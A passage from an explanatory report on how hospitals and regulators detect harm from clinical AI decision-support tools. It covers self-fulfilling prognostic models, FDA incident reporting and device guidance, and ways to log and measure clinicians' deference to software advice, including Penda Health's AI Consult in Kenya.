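In the mathematical version, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the hospital has previously treated either everyone or no one. It then treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The model is self-fulfilling if

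AUC after the new rule ≥ AUC before the new rule

and harmful if either group has worse outcomes than before. A model can meet both conditions. In fact, if a treatment helps both groups and the hospital takes it away from those with the worse prognosis, the AUC always stays the same or rises. This is true however accurate the model was to begin with.

A change in AUC can therefore mean either harm or benefit, depending on what the hospital did before:

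| Treatment before | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The result in the table arises because the treatment changes for only one of the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, only the patients with fast-growing tumours lose their treatment, so if the gap in survival widens, those patients must be doing worse. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models of this kind without assuming unusually large treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

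Checking a model's calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that stays well calibrated after the hospital starts using it can't have improved treatment. The predictions stay correct for a group only if its treatment hasn't changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. For example, if 40% of a group survived with a treatment and 40% still survive after the hospital withdraws it, the treatment made no difference to that group's survival.

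Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and patients differ in many ways, so the table can't show whether a model is causing harm on an ordinary ward. Van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend using it to evaluate new models. The proof also assumes that the hospital applies the model's threshold without exceptions, which makes the rule an automated decision. If doctors sometimes departed from the rule, the effect would be weaker and there would be some evidence of what treatment can do.

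Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argue that it is an overstatement to say that any model that doesn't predict the effects of treatment may be futile or harmful. They point out that such a model is meant to estimate a patient's risk, whether or not changing a risk factor would change the outcome. This is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker one of how people may use them. *From algorithms to action* explains that a prediction assumes doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. A user who doesn't know this can easily read "likely to die" as "treatment won't help".

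### Correct warnings that look false

A warning that leads to successful treatment looks like a false alarm when someone later compares it with the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal.

Suppose that staff respond to 100 warnings of low blood pressure, and that 60 of the patients would have developed it without treatment. If treatment prevents 45 of these cases, only 15 of the warnings appear to have been correct. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) discusses this problem.

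Staff may respond by ignoring the warnings, or the hospital may withdraw the model. If staff ignore the warnings, 60 of the next 100 patients will develop low blood pressure, and the model will seem four times as accurate as before, even though patients were better off when staff acted on its warnings.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect could matter for results like those of the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed much worse at Michigan Medicine than its developer had reported. A model can score badly because it transfers poorly to a new hospital or because staff prevented some of the outcomes it predicted. The second explanation applies only if staff saw the alerts and acted on them, and there is no evidence that this accounts for the poor result in Michigan. But a low score after a model goes into use doesn't by itself show that the model is bad.

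Retraining can turn the false impression into a real error. A model retrained on the treated patients may stop issuing warnings about people with these warning signs, because few of the treated patients developed low blood pressure. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. In the simulation, using a model to predict death or kidney injury could impair both that model and others that rely on the same records. A hospital that starts using a second model may therefore make its first less reliable, even if it leaves the first unchanged.

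### The missing record of unaided decisions

Even a hospital that knew every patient's true diagnosis could not tell which errors the software had caused. It would also need to know what the user would have decided without the software. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show why with illustrative figures for clinicians who use AI to look for cancer. For 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have cancer, their figures give:

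| | Clinician alone would have found the cancer | Clinician alone would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with AI finds it | 135 | 25 |
| Clinician with AI misses it | 10 | 30 |

The AI helps overall, because the clinicians miss 40 cancers with it and would have missed 55 without it. But they would have found ten of those 40 cancers without the AI. Once everyone uses the AI, the hospital can at best discover that clinicians found 160 cancers and missed 40. Those totals would be the same whether the AI had caused all of the misses or none of them.

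Reviewing individual cases may not settle the question. A reviewer who already knows where the tumour is can easily believe that any competent doctor would have seen it. Lehner and Yeo expect this hindsight bias to make people blame AI for too many misses. They cite a malpractice case, unrelated to AI, in which the patient's side won more than $800,000 even though the defence argued that a radiologist could have made the correct reading only after learning where the cancer was.

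Lehner and Yeo assume that a hospital will document 80% of the missed cancers caused by AI, but only 1% of the cancers found because of it. They worry that hospitals will therefore abandon useful software. Their worry is plausible where every missed cancer leads to a formal review, but 80% seems too high for cancers that another hospital diagnoses two years later. A hospital could wrongly blame the software for a dramatic case and also overlook a small, steady increase in ordinary misses caused by the software.

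The software's records don't show whether doctors are deferring to it either. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues that an evaluation should compare a person using AI with both the person alone and the AI alone on the same cases. A hospital that stores the software's outputs can reconstruct what the AI alone would have decided, but not what the doctors alone would have decided. If doctors agree with the software about 970 of 1,000 patients, they may have deferred to it every time, or they may have reached the same conclusions themselves.

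Experiments like the one by Jabbour and colleagues avoid this problem by recording unaided decisions first. A trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the software allows a similar comparison between groups of patients, although each patient's outcome is still known either with the software or without it, not both.

The comparison also becomes outdated when the software changes. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, note that running a new trial for every update is usually infeasible. They propose a way to use an old trial to estimate the range of effects a new model might have. They assume that people trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help more and its wrong ones do more harm. If that is right, each error could do more harm after an upgrade, even as errors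 become rarer.

A hospital could keep a comparison group by leaving the software off for some patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a stricter version, in which some patients don't receive the treatment a model recommends. Withholding a treatment that probably works would be hard to justify. Asking users to record their own decision before they see the output is less risky, but it takes time and removes some of the convenience the hospital bought the software for.

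Switching the software off after several years would not recover the original baseline. If AI caused the drop in the Polish specialists' unaided adenoma detection, a later comparison there would measure the software against doctors it had already made worse at detecting adenomas on their own, and its benefit would look larger than it was. It is therefore safest to record how well people decide on their own before the software is introduced.

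## What incident reports miss and who is required to monitor

Hospitals seldom know what a doctor would have decided without the software, but someone may still notice a single bad case and report it. In the US, these reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database that is the FDA's main tool for tracking the safety of devices on sale. A case of harm from trusting software too much can be lost at every stage before it reaches the database.

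### From a missed fracture to the FDA

In a hypothetical case, an emergency doctor reads "no fracture" on the screen at night and sends home a patient with a broken wrist bone. Three weeks later, a surgeon at another hospital finds the break.

To report a software error, the surgeon first has to suspect a mistake, but some fractures don't show on an early X-ray. She then has to suspect the software, but the first hospital's notes may say only "X-ray normal". Most likely she treats the wrist without asking whether software was involved.

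If she does call the first hospital, its staff may log the case as a fracture that a doctor missed. They will record that software was involved only if someone asks what was on the screen that night.

If the hospital then tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer has to decide whether to report the case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the FDA's rules, which require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. User error counts as a possible factor. But a program that detects 90% of fractures, as advertised, still misses one in ten, so the manufacturer may see no malfunction. It may also conclude that the doctor should have looked at the X-ray.

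The last obstacle is the form, which classifies each report as a malfunction, an injury or a death. Babic and colleagues point out that the database does not track operators' mistakes or how operators and the device affect each other. Even a conscientious reporter therefore has no box to record whether the doctor examined the X-ray or relied on the device's result. The reporter may mention it in the free text, but anyone who counts reports by category won't see it.

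These losses compound. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if half the remaining cases were lost at each of four stages, about 6 in 100 would reach the FDA.

### What 266 reports contain

Researchers searched the database for 508 devices that earlier studies had listed as using AI or machine learning. They found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about 25 devices that they could confirm used machine learning. They sorted the reports by main cause. A device problem is a fault in the product or in the data it collects. A use problem is a mistake in operating the product, or using it for an unintended purpose.

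| Main cause | Reports | Reports of harm to a patient | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use problem | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Use problems made up only 7% of the reports, but they were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 7.

The reporting rules may explain why misusing a device appears four times as dangerous as a fault in it. A manufacturer must report a serious malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but a doctor who follows a wrong result without consequences has not caused a malfunction. Harmless use problems may therefore be missing from the database, which would make use problems look more dangerous than they are. For the same reason, 7% is probably too low an estimate of how often use problems occur.

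The reports also provide little evidence about AI advice in general, because 184 of the 266 involve a single mammography device, mostly for mechanical failures such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped halfway. The most common harm was an extra dose of X-rays, in 23 of the 43 harmful events, often because staff had to repeat a scan.

Most of the use problems did not involve deference either. Eleven of the 18 were mistakes in operating a device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning the patient badly. The other seven involved using a device against its instructions, and five of those were the heart attacks during a "normal" rhythm. Only one of the 43 harmful events clearly involved someone who relied on a result for more than it could show. This was the patient who delayed seeking emergency care.

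The search covered almost seven years of reports and included programs that look for blocked arteries in stroke patients, but it found no report of a doctor mistaking a missing flag for an all-clear. Less than six months after that period ended, the FDA warned doctors about this mistake. The agency's information may have come from later reports or from outside the database.

Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and the remaining 14 were voluntary. Manufacturers know their products best, but they have an interest in how a report assigns blame. One wrote that its device "likely had no malfunction" and that the incident was "a result of user error", an explanation that leaves no defect to fix. In two more useful reports, a maker of radiotherapy planning software said that the device had worked as designed, but that it would consider changes to prevent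 similar mistakes.

### Reports without dates or places

Babic and colleagues examined a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a list of 823 AI devices. Two products account for 63% of them: a laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and a blood glucose meter for use at home. (The paper also puts more than 98% of the reports down to fewer than five devices, but its own table gives the four largest product categories only 82%.)

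Many of the reports lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 65% comes from the paper's counts, 610 of 943 reports, although its text gives 73%.

No one can calculate the discovery delay for a case with a missing date. Without the reporter's occupation, a regulator often can't tell whether the person involved could have checked the output. However, these gaps may have less to do with AI than the comparison suggests. Over a quarter of the reports concern the home glucose meter, whose manufacturer described users who refused to help investigate a problem or never replied. Reports about hospital software might be more complete.

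The categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the set involved users of the glucose meter, but neither report suggested that the meter was responsible.

In another case, a patient's heart analysis came back negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst and reported the event as an injury. Babic and colleagues consider this label inaccurate because the device did not cause the injury. That view seems too narrow, because a false all-clear harms the patient whether the software or the analyst made the mistake. A database that left out such cases would be even less useful for studying how people and software fail together.

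More fundamentally, some harmful outputs are not malfunctions. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. If the device gives the same prediction for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's case shows it, so a system built on reports of individual events can't detect it.

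Nor does it catch a correct output that people misread. Another of their examples is a diabetes program that reports a patient's risk as log odds, defined as

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of disease. A score of 0 then means a 50% risk, and a score of −1 means about 27%. A nurse who doesn't know the scale could easily take a score of 0 to mean no risk and send the patient home. The program would have worked perfectly, so there would be no malfunction to report.

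### Counting reports and recalls

Several studies have counted reports or recalls across most of the AI devices on the US market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers both reports and recalls. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) analyses the causes of recalls. The American Hospital Association summarised a third study in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

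| Source | AI devices examined | Incident reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489, about 36 devices | 113, of 40 devices |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not counted | 162 |
| AHA | 950 | Not counted | 182, of 60 devices |

The lists of devices overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The number of reports also depends heavily on how researchers match them to devices, which is one reason Babic and colleagues found almost twice as many as Lin and colleagues.

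In Lin and colleagues' study, about 95% of the devices had no incident report. Some of these devices may be safe, some may hardly be in use, and others may have caused harm that nobody reported. The lack of a report is weak evidence that a device is safe, because 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no incident report linked to them.

Devices from 2021 or later were less likely to have a report than older ones (2% compared with 7%). Newer products may be safer, but they had also been on sale for less time, so harm that takes years to discover would not yet have been reported.

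Recalls reveal deference even less well than reports do. A recall corrects or removes a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces, and software that people trust too much may comply with all of them. Chen and colleagues found that software design caused 68 of the 162 AI recalls (42%) and use error caused two. Use error is also rare among medical devices in general, at 273 of 43,100 recalls. These causes come mainly from the manufacturers' own investigations, and 37 of the AI recalls were still under investigation.

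The study that AHA summarised is more encouraging about the speed of discovery, with about 43% of recalls coming within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, so some wrong outputs are found quickly. But the 43% figure probably overstates how early faults are found, because a device authorised in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study. AHA lists the short follow-up of newer devices among the study's limitations. The figure also excludes faults that nobody had found.

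### What reports can find

Incident reports are still useful because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. A hospital that audits a program's accuracy has to decide in advance what to measure, while someone who reports an incident only has to describe what happened.

With the home heart monitors, for example, it took patients' own accounts to show how they had understood the word "normal". One clear account is enough to show that a mistake is possible, even if nobody knows how many people have made it.

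Another of the 266 reports describes an accident that few safety tests would have included. During the COVID-19 pandemic, someone planning a patient's radiotherapy from home on a small laptop clicked the wrong function and moved the target area. The people who formally reviewed and approved the plan didn't notice, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The report mentions no harm to the patient.

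Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that tests before release can't fully predict how a system will behave in complex settings, so regulators need a way to learn from its use. This argument is strongest for rare and unexpected failures, and weaker for a small rise in missed cancers, where each case looks ordinary and no one has a reason to report it.

Reports also can't show how common a problem is, since the database does not record how often people use each device. Ten reports would be a much higher rate for a program that has read a thousand scans than for one that has read a million. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer with many reports may just be more diligent about filing them. They also describe a hospital monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, a failure that could kill someone but had only two reports.

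### Who must report to the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have the duty to report. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to do so, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

The 30 days begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so the deadline limits only the delay after someone has connected the harm to the software. In the earlier example of the family practice whose software began to miss eye disease, a manufacturer that first heard of the problem after 22 months could report it 30 days later and still be on time.

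Patients, carers and clinicians can also report voluntarily and directly to the FDA, but non-expert users have to know that this option exists and suspect that the device is at fault. Someone who feels well after a false all-clear has no reason to report.

These duties apply only to medical devices, and some decision support software does not legally count as one. The FDA explained which software it considers a device in guidance issued on January 6, 2026, and reissued on January 29. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes from the 2022 version incremental.

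According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, software is not a device if it meets all of four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
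- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The first condition keeps most of the products discussed so far, including the software that reads mammograms and brain scans, under the device rules. Software that advises patients or their carers also counts as a device, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA may still not enforce the requirements for some of these products if it considers the risk low.

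According to the guidance, automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition. An alert for sepsis or stroke remains a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

The FDA is more lenient towards software that offers a single answer. A specific recommendation fails the third condition, so the software is legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Faruq and Deoras gave pairs of examples:

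| Purpose | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA oversight continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Back pain | Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Infection | Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and recent treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
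| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after surgery | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

Urgency is a poor guide to how long harm will stay hidden, though it is sensible to consider. A missed stroke may become apparent within hours, but if software overestimates the risk of a lung transplant and the patient never gets one, nobody can find out that the prediction was wrong. Yet of the two, the transplant software is the one the FDA does not plan to oversee as a device.

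Users may lack expertise as well as time. A doctor who rarely treats infections could spend an hour on an antibiotic recommendation and still not know that it was wrong. The FDA mainly addresses this by recommending that developers provide more information, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients' data they used, and what is missing from the current patient's record. This information would help a specialist more than it would help this doctor.

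Under the guidance, developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but they need not show that users do so in practice. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding, although the four conditions are part of the law.

The device rules don't require anyone to tell the FDA about an injury involving software that falls outside the definition of a device. In practice, the same is true of software for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The database could therefore hold the least information about the products that rely most on a professional's independent check.

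### Monitoring after approval

An incident report depends on someone noticing a problem, so finding unnoticed problems requires monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper does not give the number of tools reviewed. Manufacturers may also have plans they haven't published, so the figure is better evidence of what buyers can find out than of what manufacturers do.

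The same caution applies to the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. Lin and colleagues found no safety assessment results for 496 of 691 devices (72%). The summaries listed user error as a risk for only 30 devices and reported patient outcomes, such as survival, for only three. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA more than appears in the summary, but a hospital reading it will usually learn nothing about how people might misuse the product.

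Much of the monitoring therefore falls to hospitals. Dolin and colleagues describe it as mostly manual and sporadic, with clinicians checking average performance. By the time they notice a decline, patients may already have been seriously harmed. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients. The main practical obstacle is that hospitals need verified cases to measure accuracy, and these arrive late, cost money or don't exist.

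A manufacturer that supplies 100 hospitals could see a pattern that no single hospital could, but only if the hospitals sent it their cases.

The FDA has begun to consider new rules for generative AI, the type that produces text or images. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on August 18 that asked for views on several topics, including monitoring after release, but a discussion paper creates no duties. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device manufacturers, supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

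This is a reasonable start, but much depends on how the FDA measures independence. A chatbot that drafts advice for a nurse to approve has little independence by design, but if the nurse approves 99% of drafts within five seconds, the chatbot is close to making the decisions itself. A rating based only on the design would miss this, and a manufacturer can't know about it before release without testing the product under realistic conditions.

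The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, has articles on human oversight, on the organisations that use AI systems and on monitoring by manufacturers after release. Lin and colleagues contrast it with the US, where the White House issued an order in January 2025 repealing AI policies it considered barriers to innovation. The difference in practice is smaller for now, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review in July 2026.

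### Proposals for better reporting

Babic and colleagues suggest adding quarterly updates from manufacturers to the current system. Manufacturers would report significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. They would also check whether the device gives similar patients similar results and works equally well for different groups. For serious injuries and deaths, Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation before anyone files a report.

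The quarterly updates would address the errors that appear only in totals. They could have revealed the family practice's new camera in the eye-disease example, if the practice had told the manufacturer about it. Independent investigations would make reports more reliable, but they could delay a warning about a danger to other patients. A quick preliminary report followed by an investigation would avoid that delay.

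Neither change would show whether users check the advice. Babic and colleagues recognise that human error may not fit into a database of incidents, and they discuss a different remedy: a label, like those on food, listing the kinds of patients whose data the manufacturer used to train and test the device. They expect such labels to massively reduce analysts' errors. This is optimistic, because the heart monitor's label already said the device could not detect heart attacks.

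In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI in general, based on those for drugs, devices and transport. Its designers would have to decide which events people report, what information they give, who must report and by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for less serious ones. They worry that a broader requirement would discourage people from taking part, or produce more poor reports than the regulator could handle.

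This concern is reasonable, and the FDA's database suggests that more reports alone don't help. But the proposed system is passive, meaning it relies on people to report what they have noticed. Better incentives would help when a manufacturer doesn't want to report or a hospital fears blame, but they would do little when a surgeon never suspects the software.

Voluntary reports of near misses may be more useful for this problem. When a radiologist reads a scan in the morning and finds a fracture that the software and the emergency doctor both missed, the radiologist has caught the error within hours, possibly before the patient has suffered lasting harm. Only 11 of the 266 reports described near misses of any kind.

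An incident report would be most informative if the form had fields for what the software showed, whether the user saw it before deciding, and whether they looked at anything else. Filling these in would take a minute on the same day, but three weeks later the user may not remember the answers.

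## Measuring how people use the advice

An incident report can show what one user did in a case that went wrong. To find out whether users generally defer to a program, a hospital needs the same information about ordinary cases, including those where nobody noticed a problem.

### What to log

The examples in the table come from the invented case of the emergency doctor who missed a broken wrist bone at night.

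| What to log | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown, and when | "No fracture", 2:14 a.m. | Output that appears after the decision can't have influenced it |
| User's role | Emergency doctor | Some users can check the output and others can't |
| Judgement before seeing the output, where possible | "Probably broken" | Shows whether the user changed their mind |
| Final decision | Sent home without a cast | Shows whether the user followed the output |
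| Time taken | 20 seconds | Very quick acceptance suggests that the user did not check |
| Later verified answer | Broken wrist bone, found three weeks later | Shows whether the output was right |

Software can record most of this automatically, apart from the first judgement and the verified answer.

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, introduced AI Consult in February 2024. At first, the tool gave clinicians an LLM's comments on a patient when they clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed logs that recorded only the visit's number, date and clinic, whether and how often the clinician used the tool, the type of comment requested, and any thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers could tell from these logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits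 in eight months, but not whether anyone had followed bad advice.

Clinicians' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were no substitute. They rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the last three months of the same period and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). The ratings and the review aren't strictly comparable, because the physicians reviewed only the longest type of comment, which made up about 15% of use. But users have to recognise bad advice before they give it a thumbs down, and those who defer to it usually haven't recognised it.

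Even a full log may not show whether a user checked the AI's advice before following it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, who works at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A newer version of AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri changed her decision because of the AI, but only after looking for other evidence, which is how decision support should work. If she had referred the boy without listening to his heart, the log could have been identical except for the time taken. Recording what the user examined or tested after seeing the output would therefore help.

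### Why the agreement rate misleads

The easiest figure to calculate is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the software's output. In the notation of the earlier error formula, it is

A = e·w + (1 − e)·r

where e is the system's error rate, w the acceptance of wrong advice and r the acceptance of right advice. Suppose that an update doubles the system's error rate from 10% to 20%, and that the expert and the non-expert from the earlier example keep their habits:

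| Who decides | System's error rate | Agreement rate | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who checks | 10% | 89.5% | 105 | 85 |
| Expert who checks | 20% | 84.0% | 160 | 120 |
| Non-expert who defers | 10% | 97.7% | 23 | 113 |
| Non-expert who defers | 20% | 97.4% | 26 | 206 |

Override counts give the least warning where users defer most. In a department of experts, overrides rise by half, and someone will probably ask why. Among the non-experts, 93 more patients in every 1,000 receive a wrong decision, but there are only three more overrides.

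For each percentage point that the system's error rate rises, the agreement rate falls by r − w points, which is 0.55 for the expert and 0.03 for the non-expert. If a user overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, their agreement rate stays the same when the error rate rises, even if they override half of all outputs.

A low rate of use can also be falsely reassuring, because it can hide the adoption of harmful advice. In 62% of the Penda visits that the physicians reviewed, clinicians made no changes to their notes in response to the AI. Yet they appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully and another 42 partly. Agweyu and colleagues report that no patients came to harm as a result, and that in 118 visits the AI's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes.

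Acceptance of wrong advice was thus 22% or 58%, depending on whether partial adoption counts. This supports Sivaraman and colleagues' objection to treating reliance as yes-or-no. A log needs a category for partial acceptance, and ideally a note of which part the user accepted. The 58% may also somewhat overstate deference. In 37 cases the harmful output left out an important possible diagnosis, and a clinician who never thought of that diagnosis would appear to have adopted the advice even if it had not influenced them.

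### Measures that reveal deference

#### Practice cases with wrong advice

The most direct way to measure how often staff accept wrong advice is to give them practice cases in which the advice is known to be wrong. A hospital can take old cases with verified answers, including some its own software got wrong, and have staff work through them in a training copy of the program. The software's real mistakes are better than invented ones because they are the kind users will meet. They should include some cases where the software missed a problem and reported that nothing was wrong.

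These cases must stay out of live care. A planted error in a real patient's record could lead to treatment before anyone removes it, and staff who know about planted errors may start to doubt correct warnings.

Most of the practice cases should come with correct advice, because a user who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A few should come with no advice, to show how often the user would have been wrong anyway. The testing mainly requires staff time and preparing new cases when the software changes.

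People probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested, so a good result is weak evidence that they check on an ordinary night shift. A bad result is more informative, because if telephone call handlers accept 95% of the wrong advice even during a test, the service can't count them as a safeguard. It should treat the program as making automated decisions and check its accuracy in some other way.

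#### A first judgement

A first judgement separates users who already agreed with the software from users who changed their minds. The non-expert in the example would have been wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases without the system. If they record a judgement before seeing each output, the log shows:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement already matched the output | 740 | 40 | 780 |
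| User switched to the output | 142 | 55 | 197 |
| User kept a different answer | 18 | 5 | 23 |

The 97.7% agreement rate consists of 780 cases in which the user independently agreed with the AI and 197 in which the user switched to its answer. The user switched in 197 of 220 disagreements, or 90%, and the hospital can calculate this rate on the same day without knowing any of the true diagnoses. Once the diagnoses are verified, the hospital can also see which switches corrected a mistake and which introduced one.

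First judgements also give an earlier warning when the software gets worse. Suppose its error rate doubles while the user stays as accurate as before, both on cases the software gets right and on cases it gets wrong. First judgements will then differ from the output in about 262 cases instead of 220, but final overrides will still rise by only three. In many of the extra cases, the user noticed a problem and then deferred to the software, so the hospital can't see the disagreement unless it recorded the first judgement.

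Asking users for a first judgement changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. They have to think about the case before seeing the output, so they may defer to it less than they normally would. Busy users may also click any answer to get to the output. A hospital could limit the burden by asking in a random 5% of cases, but this doesn't work if the software has sorted the patients before the user sees them.

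#### Random negative results

If the software and the user both miss a disease, the user's first judgement will show only that they agreed. To find these cases, a hospital can have an expert re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the software cleared. In the earlier example of a screening tool that got worse after an update, such a review could reveal that the share of cleared patients who were ill rose from 2.4% (20 of 830) to 4.7% (40 of 850).

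The review takes a lot of expert time because most checks find nothing. Before the update, an expert would have had to examine about 42 cleared patients to find one who was ill. An expert rereading the same X-ray may miss the same faint fracture, so another test or a later hospital diagnosis is better evidence than a second look. The review does have an immediate benefit because the clinic can call back any ill patients it finds.

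#### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, software runs on real cases without showing its output to users. Before launch, this lets a hospital test the software on its own patients. If the hospital keeps some users in shadow mode after launch, it can also see how often they reach the same decision as the software without seeing its output.

The two groups need to be similar, so random assignment of users is best. The main risk is that a correct and urgent warning about a patient in the shadow group stays hidden from the clinician. A hospital should decide beforehand which hidden outputs, if any, are serious enough to show to the clinician, even though showing them weakens the comparison.

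#### Work without the AI

A shadow group doesn't show whether people who use the software are losing their own skills. To measure that, the hospital has to test those users without the software from time to time and compare the results with their performance before it arrived. Specialists who read images can be tested on archived cases at no risk to patients. Testing colonoscopy skills requires a real patient, who goes without the AI's help for that examination.

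Retesting people after a few weeks without the AI might show whether a poor result reflects lost skill or only reduced attention. A good result is also uncertain if doctors try harder when they know someone is measuring them.

### Penda Health's programme in Kenya

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a specialist to ask, so they can check a piece of advice in some cases but not in others.

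In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version of AI Consult that runs in the background, described by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It reviews the notes each time a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the medication, and responds in one of three colours:

- Green: a tick that means the AI has no concerns.
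- Yellow: a bell that means it has moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red: a pop-up about a safety-critical problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

After a red warning, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. If they change it, the AI reviews the notes again. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last response on at least one part of the visit was red.

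Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, who did not see its output. In the first weeks, the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning, was 35–40% in both groups. The comparison showed that nearly as many visits would have ended without a red warning if the clinicians had never seen the tool. Without the shadow group, Penda might have seen it as a success that more than 60% of visits ended with no red warning.

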